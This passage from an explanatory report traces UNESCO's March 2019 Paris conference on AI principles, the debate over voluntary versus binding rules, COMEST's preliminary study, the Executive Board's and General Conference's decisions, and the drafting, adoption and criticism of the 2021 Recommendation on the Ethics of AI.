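In the fourth plenary, Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond, a UN Assistant Secretary-General, made the sharpest recorded criticism of voluntary rules. He linked the preference for non-binding agreements to a shift among states from cooperation to competition, and warned that "we cannot rely on everyone to be good". He said that if governments left AI to the market, people would get useful applications but lose privacy, and inequality would grow.

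His argument is strongest where good behaviour costs money. If two companies sell hiring software and only one spends heavily on testing it for discrimination, the other can charge less. A voluntary code leaves the careful company at this disadvantage, while a law requiring both to test removes it. A law can also give applicants who are discriminated against a right to compensation, which a company's promise usually does not.

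According to UNESCO's summary, most private-sector organisations preferred "non-binding regulations or soft governance". No company was on the fourth panel to explain this preference. Among executives, Seng Yee Lau of the Chinese technology company Tencent, who spoke in the first plenary, came closest to defending it. He wanted an open environment for AI in which companies complemented policymakers' work and shared responsibility. In a Financial Times interview that WARC summarised, he traced Tencent's slogan "tech for good" to the idea that goodness comes from within a person and is not enforced by governments.

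Three arguments support soft rules better than a company's good intentions do. First, a company or professional body can revise a code much faster than states can amend a treaty. Speakers complained that international instruments had historically followed innovation, when AI needed rules that anticipated it. Second, a binding rule based on a misunderstanding may be hard to remove. Jernej Pikalo, Slovenia's education minister, said that governments needed to understand the issues before they could regulate, and Al Olama made a similar point about ethics and the uses of AI. Third, a voluntary agreement may attract states that would refuse to sign a treaty. These are stronger reasons to start with soft rules than to rely on them permanently.

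WARC noted that the Chinese authorities often demanded that WeChat, the messaging service owned by Lau's company, Tencent, censor political posts. A company's ethics offer users little protection when a government makes such demands. A binding rule wouldn't necessarily help either, since governments can make censorship binding. These users need law that also restrains governments, as human rights law is meant to do.

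Gabriella Battaini-Dragoni represented that approach on the fourth panel. She was Deputy Secretary General of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that then had 47 member states and is separate from the European Union. According to the Council of Europe's *The Deputy Secretary General at the UNESCO High Level Conference* (2019), she reminded the panel that "living in the digital age does not make human rights obsolete". A week earlier, Dunja Mijatović, the organisation's Commissioner for Human Rights, had argued that the existing framework must apply to AI. Mijatović (2019), in *Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights calls for human rights*, mentioned automated decisions in social benefits as one area of concern.

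The main advantage of this approach is that the law already exists, so no one has to wait for a treaty on AI. If a state uses a program that unfairly cuts off someone's benefits, that person may be able to challenge the decision in a national court and, if that fails, take a human rights claim to the European Court of Human Rights. Brett Solomon, then head of the digital rights group Access Now, made the same case in Helsinki in a post that the Ethical Journalism Network reproduced. He called ethics important but wanted to move to human rights because they are enforceable. Access Now's *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* later described many of the ethics guidelines of 2018 as "toothless".

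But existing law has gaps. The European Convention on Human Rights covers only Europe and binds states, not companies. States must protect people from some private abuses, but a victim may need years of litigation to enforce that duty, and may never learn that a program made the decision. UNESCO's summary of Battaini-Dragoni's own panel says that existing laws "are fast becoming not fit for purpose", while an earlier panel had recommended building on them. The two positions can be compatible, since a right to equal treatment may remain sound while the procedures for proving discrimination become outdated.

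The Council of Europe soon acted on this. According to its records, its member governments asked a committee in September 2019 to examine whether AI needed its own legal framework, based on the Council's human rights standards. Liability was still unresolved in July 2026, when experts at the first UN summit on AI governance debated who is legally responsible when AI causes harm, according to *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?* (Johnson, 2026).

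### The audience poll

During the fourth plenary, the moderators' panel used the conference app to ask the audience how optimistic they were about the chances of UNESCO and other international organisations coordinating developments in AI. More than 200 people replied, and on average they were "relatively optimistic".

This result is weak evidence on whether coordination would work. The respondents had chosen to attend a UNESCO event and then to answer, so they were probably more sympathetic to international organisations than most people, or most AI developers. UNESCO's report gives the average but not the distribution, so respondents may have been split between enthusiasts and sceptics. The question also covered several organisations at once and did not specify what they would coordinate, although agreeing on a list of principles is much easier than agreeing on inspections or limits. UNESCO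 adds that the answer might differ according to the type of AI and its use.

### The "clear consensus"

On 6 March, two days after the conference, UNESCO said in a press release that "a clear consensus emerged" on the need for human-centred governance of AI. It reported that participants from governments, companies, universities and civil society had called for open data that respected privacy, data that represented everyone, and ethical principles based on transparency and accountability.

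This was UNESCO's own account of the discussion. UNESCO does not appear to have published any declaration that participants negotiated, voted on or signed, and in its advance notice it had promised only dialogue. Digital Watch had listed the purpose as raising awareness and promoting reflection, "especially with regards to transparency and accountability". The two principles in the press release were therefore on the agenda before the conference began. In her talk in May, Azoulay described the conference as part of UNESCO's role as a "laboratory of ideas" and treated UNESCO's work on norms separately.

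Other meetings in the same series did produce texts. The forum in Benguérir issued an outcome statement, and the Beijing conference in May 2019 led to the Beijing Consensus on AI and education. The March conference differed even more from a formal negotiation. Governments negotiated UNESCO's later recommendation on AI ethics in two sessions of a week each, in April and June 2021, with around 300 participants representing 102 member states, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021).

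The consensus was probably real, but it was easy to reach, because hardly anyone would argue in public for AI governance that ignores human beings. A company that wants voluntary codes can support transparency as readily as an official who wants binding law. The press release includes Hochschild Drummond's warning about non-binding agreements but omits the private sector's preference for them. UNESCO's synthesis report also records agreement in the last two plenaries that UNESCO should help shape the debate, though one of the panellists in the fourth plenary, Moez Chakchouk, was from UNESCO.

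Little independent reporting is available to compare with this account. Speech Technology and UP' Magazine published versions of the press release, and the engineers' federation WFEO repeated much of its wording. Digital Watch wrote its own report, but it mostly summarised the speeches without judging them. No detailed critical account of the conference seems to exist.

The panels included speakers from Tencent and NEC, but nobody from Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon, Apple or OpenAI, although IBM had given one of the opening talks. Most of the absent companies already had their own ethics initiative, which Gènéthique identified as the Partnership on AI. Their absence also made a consensus easier to reach but less useful, because they were developing much of the technology that the principles would cover.

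The panels also did not include anyone from the research groups best known for work on catastrophic risks from AI, such as people losing control of very capable systems. UNESCO's summary mentions artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, only in passing, as a reason for nations to consider how humanity can live with AI. The panels focused on harms that were already visible, such as bias and unequal access, and largely did not examine what "human-centred" governance would require if humans could no longer reliably correct or stop a system.

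## From the conference to the decision to draft a recommendation

UNESCO already had a written proposal for an AI instrument when the conference opened in Paris. Azoulay had asked COMEST for a preliminary study in August 2018, and the finished version is dated 26 February 2019, six days before the conference. UNESCO later attached the study to the paper it sent to the General Conference, published in Spanish as *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo* (2019).

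### COMEST's argument for an instrument

Eleven members of COMEST, three outside experts and a UNESCO staff member worked on the study. Two philosophers, Peter-Paul Verbeek and Marie-Hélène Parizeau, led the group, which also included a Milan appeal judge, a Mexican telecommunications commissioner and a programme officer from the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19. None of the fifteen worked for an AI company. Some had first-hand knowledge of the competing texts, since the Mexican commissioner belonged to the OECD's expert group and another member helped run the IEEE's initiative.

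Their argument starts from the claim that AI is a cognitive technology. Algorithms already influenced which news people read and which music they heard, and AI systems advised doctors, scientists and judges. That put AI inside UNESCO's fields of education, science, culture and communication. Verbeek made the argument briefly at a UN forum in April 2019, where, according to ITU's transcript, he called AI "a technology of the mind" and said that UNESCO "is all about the life of the mind". This is a good reason for UNESCO to study AI in schools or newsrooms, but a weaker one for it to adopt a general instrument on AI, which would also set norms for software that prices insurance or steers a lorry.

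The study recommends that schools teach people the basics of AI and critical thinking, and that engineers learn ethics. In science, according to the study, AI challenges the idea of explanation, because a program may predict a disease accurately without anyone knowing why it made that prediction. In culture, AI raises questions about artists' rights and pay. Gender bias can enter when people design an algorithm, choose the data or use the results, so correcting the data alone may not remove it. The study also recommends that developers account for the environmental impact of the whole production cycle, and that AI never escape human control.

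COMEST used this survey to draw up a list of general principles, including human rights, inclusiveness, human autonomy, explainability, accountability, democracy and sustainability. Much of this overlaps with the OECD's list, but COMEST went further by calling on governments to report regularly on their use of AI in policing, intelligence and security, which would let outsiders see some of the uses that governments are most inclined to keep secret.

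COMEST and UNESCO's staff gave two main reasons for a global text: AI crosses borders, so lasting solutions have to be global, and the number of national and regional declarations on AI ethics had risen sharply in 2018. That rise could also suggest that the world already had enough principles. UNESCO answered that its near-universal membership could bring together rich and poor countries with different moral traditions, which the other bodies could not.

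The study also compares a declaration with a recommendation. In its covering paper, UNESCO concludes that a recommendation would be more flexible and better suited to complex ethical questions because it is not binding. This explains why UNESCO did not propose a convention, but it does not favour a recommendation over a declaration, which is also not binding. The better argument for a recommendation is that it requires states to report on what they have done. The Executive Board made this argument most clearly.

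### The Executive Board's conditions

Four days after the conference, UNESCO's *Provisional Agenda and Timetable of Work* (2019) listed the possible instrument as item 42 of 43 for the Board's April session. The Director-General had proposed it, while member states had proposed the other eight "additional items". It probably came so late in the list because COMEST had finished the study only ten days earlier. The agenda also included a proposal for an AI research centre in Slovenia, whose education minister had just spoken in Paris.

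The Board met from 3 to 17 April. Its members welcomed the study and agreed that no internationally accepted ethical framework covered all uses of AI. Many thought a recommendation could both set out principles and influence national policy, and that states could learn from one another's reports.

UNESCO's summary of the discussion records several concerns but no outright opposition, and it does not name any state. Members wanted UNESCO to define the scope of its work and avoid duplicating others' work, especially within the UN. They asked Azoulay to report on what other organisations were doing at their next session. The worry about duplication was reasonable, since the OECD was a month from adopting its principles.

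Developing countries' concerns received the most space. AI could widen the gap between countries with the technology and those without it, so the Board called for fair access to data, research and training. It also stressed that African countries had to take part in the drafting. In its formal decision, the Board mentioned transferring AI technology to developing countries, which would cost rich states and their companies much more than agreeing to principles.

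The Board also wanted companies and civil society to contribute, as speakers in Paris had. But it called for a "clearly intergovernmental" process, meaning that governments would settle the wording, with enough face-to-face meetings of government experts at UNESCO's headquarters. UNESCO's staff had suggested that voluntary contributions could cover part of the cost, while many Board members wanted to use the regular budget, which makes a text less dependent on the few states willing to pay extra.

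In decision 206 EX/42, the Board put the proposal on the General Conference's agenda and recommended that the General Conference ask Azoulay to draft a recommendation in time for the 2021 session. This decision was the most important step that spring because it gave the General Conference a specific form and deadline to approve.

### The resolution of November 2019

UNESCO issued its paper for the General Conference, with a draft resolution, on 30 July. The General Conference met from 12 to 27 November. Digital Policy Alert's *UNESCO adopts recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, dates the vote to 26 November, but its timeline lists the event under 27 November.

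In 40 C/Resolution 37, as UNESCO later quoted it, the General Conference decided it was "timely and relevant" to prepare an international standard-setting instrument on the ethics of AI "in the form of a recommendation". It invited the Director-General to submit a draft of the instrument to its 41st session in 2021. The resolution matches the July draft almost word for word on these points, so the states seem to have accepted the central proposal unchanged. The July draft also asked for enough face-to-face consultations between governments, as the Board had wanted.

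The resolution gave UNESCO a mandate to write principles but did not adopt any. The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination (2020) recorded that this meant a "multi-stakeholder, multicultural, multidisciplinary and pluralist" consultation. The mandate also helped UNESCO itself. Uganda National Commission for UNESCO's *Outcomes of the 40th General Conference 12-27 November 2019* reports that the session approved the organisation's first budget increase in twenty years, and that Azoulay cited the work on AI ethics as proof that "the world needs more UNESCO".

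### Whether the conference made a difference

The official papers say little about the March conference. The paper for the Board mentions it once, in a paragraph that lists ten events, and says only that UNESCO deepened its reflection there and during Mobile Learning Week. It cites no speaker or argument, and does not mention the "clear consensus" that UNESCO had announced on 6 March. The same paragraph says more about the forum in Benguérir, where participants asked for an AI strategy for Africa. The Board's summary and the draft resolution do not mention the conference. In its 2020 working paper for the drafters, UNESCO attributes the decision to COMEST's work.

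Some of the Board's views resemble what people said in Paris. For example, the Board noted that AI technologies are not neutral and may take on bias from their data. But the paper the Board was considering made the same point, so the resemblance is not evidence that the conference influenced anyone.

Azoulay also asked the Board in April to consider a recommendation on open science, meaning research that anyone can read and reuse. This proposal was on the same agenda as the AI proposal and had its own preliminary study. In November the General Conference gave it the same kind of mandate, with the same 2021 deadline. The conference on AI principles is very unlikely to have helped it, so a proposal from the Director-General could get through UNESCO's process that year without the publicity that AI received. The comparison is limited because open science is closer to UNESCO's traditional work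 and had no rival text from the OECD.

The conference may still have built support for the plan. Ministers from several member states attended, and they or their colleagues would later have to approve it. Japan helped organise the event and then helped pay for the drafting. Several Board members said in April that their countries had already supported UNESCO's reflection on AI ethics, and they may have been referring partly to the conference. But Brazil and Turkey had organised an AI seminar at UNESCO in June 2018, before Azoulay asked for the study, and UNESCO had briefed all member states on its plans on 22 January 2019. Japan's support may equally have been a reason for the conference, not a result of it.

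The evidence therefore suggests that the conference publicised a course UNESCO's leadership had already chosen. Publicity for the proposal itself was modest. The preliminary study appears in a footnote in the press release that UP' Magazine reproduced. No published record shows a state changing its position because of what it heard in Paris. If the conference changed minds, it probably did so in private conversations, which would not appear in these documents.

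### Drafting during the pandemic

UNESCO had planned for experts to meet in Paris for five days in April 2020 to write a first draft, but the COVID-19 pandemic made that impossible. The expert group, which Azoulay set up in March, worked online from the end of that month until early May, according to UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation*, dated 15 May 2020. ITEdgeNews reports that the group had 24 members and that UNESCO then consulted people from 155 countries.

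The experts revised their text in August and early September, and UNESCO sent it to member states for comment. Its roadmap set a deadline of the end of December. Governments negotiated the text in April and June 2021, the months planned two years earlier. The 102 member states that took part made up just over half of UNESCO's membership. This was a much wider group than the OECD's, but many governments that later adopted the text had not negotiated it.

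The negotiations changed some of the emphasis. The preamble to the experts' draft (UNESCO, 2020) notes that dealing with ethical concerns "should not hamper innovation". UNESCO's adopted text reads "innovation and development", which is consistent with poorer countries' worry that ethical rules might slow their growth. It also adds "fundamental freedoms" to a reference to human rights in the same passage. Changes like these let governments with different priorities accept one document, although they do not settle what a state should do when a safeguard slows development.

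UNESCO (2023) dates the Recommendation's adoption to 23 November 2021, while Digital Policy Alert dates it to the 24th, probably because the session closed that day.

### What Paris asked for and what states adopted

In Paris, Sambuli and Dawson had insisted that AI is not a moral actor and that people must keep moral agency. UNESCO took the same position in the Recommendation, asking states to ensure that responsibility always lies with people or organisations, and not to give AI systems legal personality. If a hospital's software wrongly sent a patient home, the hospital could not answer a complaint by saying that the machine decided. UNESCO does not specify how to divide the blame between the hospital, the doctor and the software company, so it leaves the hardest part of COMEST's earlier question about learning robots to national law.

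The press release after the conference had called for transparency and for data use that respected privacy, and the adopted Recommendation covers both. Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI* reports that the text calls for people to have transparency, agency and control over their personal data. People should also know when an AI system has informed a decision about them. Transparency and privacy sometimes conflict, because publishing the data behind a decision may expose the people described in it. The Recommendation acknowledges this tension and leaves states to balance the two in each context.

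Hochschild Drummond had wanted more than voluntary promises, but the Recommendation is not binding. The preliminary study had recommended a non-binding form before he spoke, and the Board chose that form in April 2019, before drafting began. The Recommendation gives states detailed policy guidance as well as principles, but a person harmed by an AI system cannot go to court on the basis of the Recommendation alone.

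### Criticism and present use

Two days after states adopted the Recommendation, Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that they would apply it on a "voluntary" basis. The Recommendation says that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring and mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result. However, some of the states that adopted the Recommendation were known to use AI for mass surveillance.

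The criticism is fair. In a recommendation, "should not" is advice, although Digital Watch called these provisions "explicit bans". A government can also describe almost any surveillance programme as targeted. UNESCO's *Reflections on the Ethical use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that UNESCO adopted the text by consensus. Consensus requires only that no state formally objects. If the text had included inspections or penalties, the governments most likely to be found in breach would have had a strong reason to object.

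JURIST's *UN countries adopt first global agreement on AI ethics* (2021) quotes a statement in which Azoulay said that the text gave states "the responsibility to apply it at their level" and that UNESCO would ask them to report regularly. Reporting puts some pressure on governments, because campaigners and journalists can compare a report with what they know. But each government writes its own report, and one that runs a secret surveillance programme is unlikely to describe it. COMEST's idea of regular reports on policing and intelligence would have addressed such programmes more directly, though it would have had the same weakness.

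The New Zealand National Commission for UNESCO's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation* says that all 193 member states adopted the text. That figure measures agreement in 2021 rather than current use. On UNESCO's usual four-year cycle, the first full round of national reports would fall around 2025. UNESCO has also produced a readiness assessment, which governments use to review their laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure for AI. Dozens of countries had started one by 2025. An assessment can show a government that, for example, nobody has the power to investigate a faulty benefits system. Creating a regulator with that power would be better evidence that the government applies the Recommendation, but the number of countries with assessments does not measure such changes.

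The count of 193 also excludes the United States, which has many of the leading AI companies. It had left UNESCO at the end of 2018, so it was not a member when the others commissioned the text or when they adopted it. Digital Policy Alert nevertheless lists it among the countries expected to implement the Recommendation. The United States rejoined in 2023, but in July 2025 it announced that it would leave again at the end of 2026.
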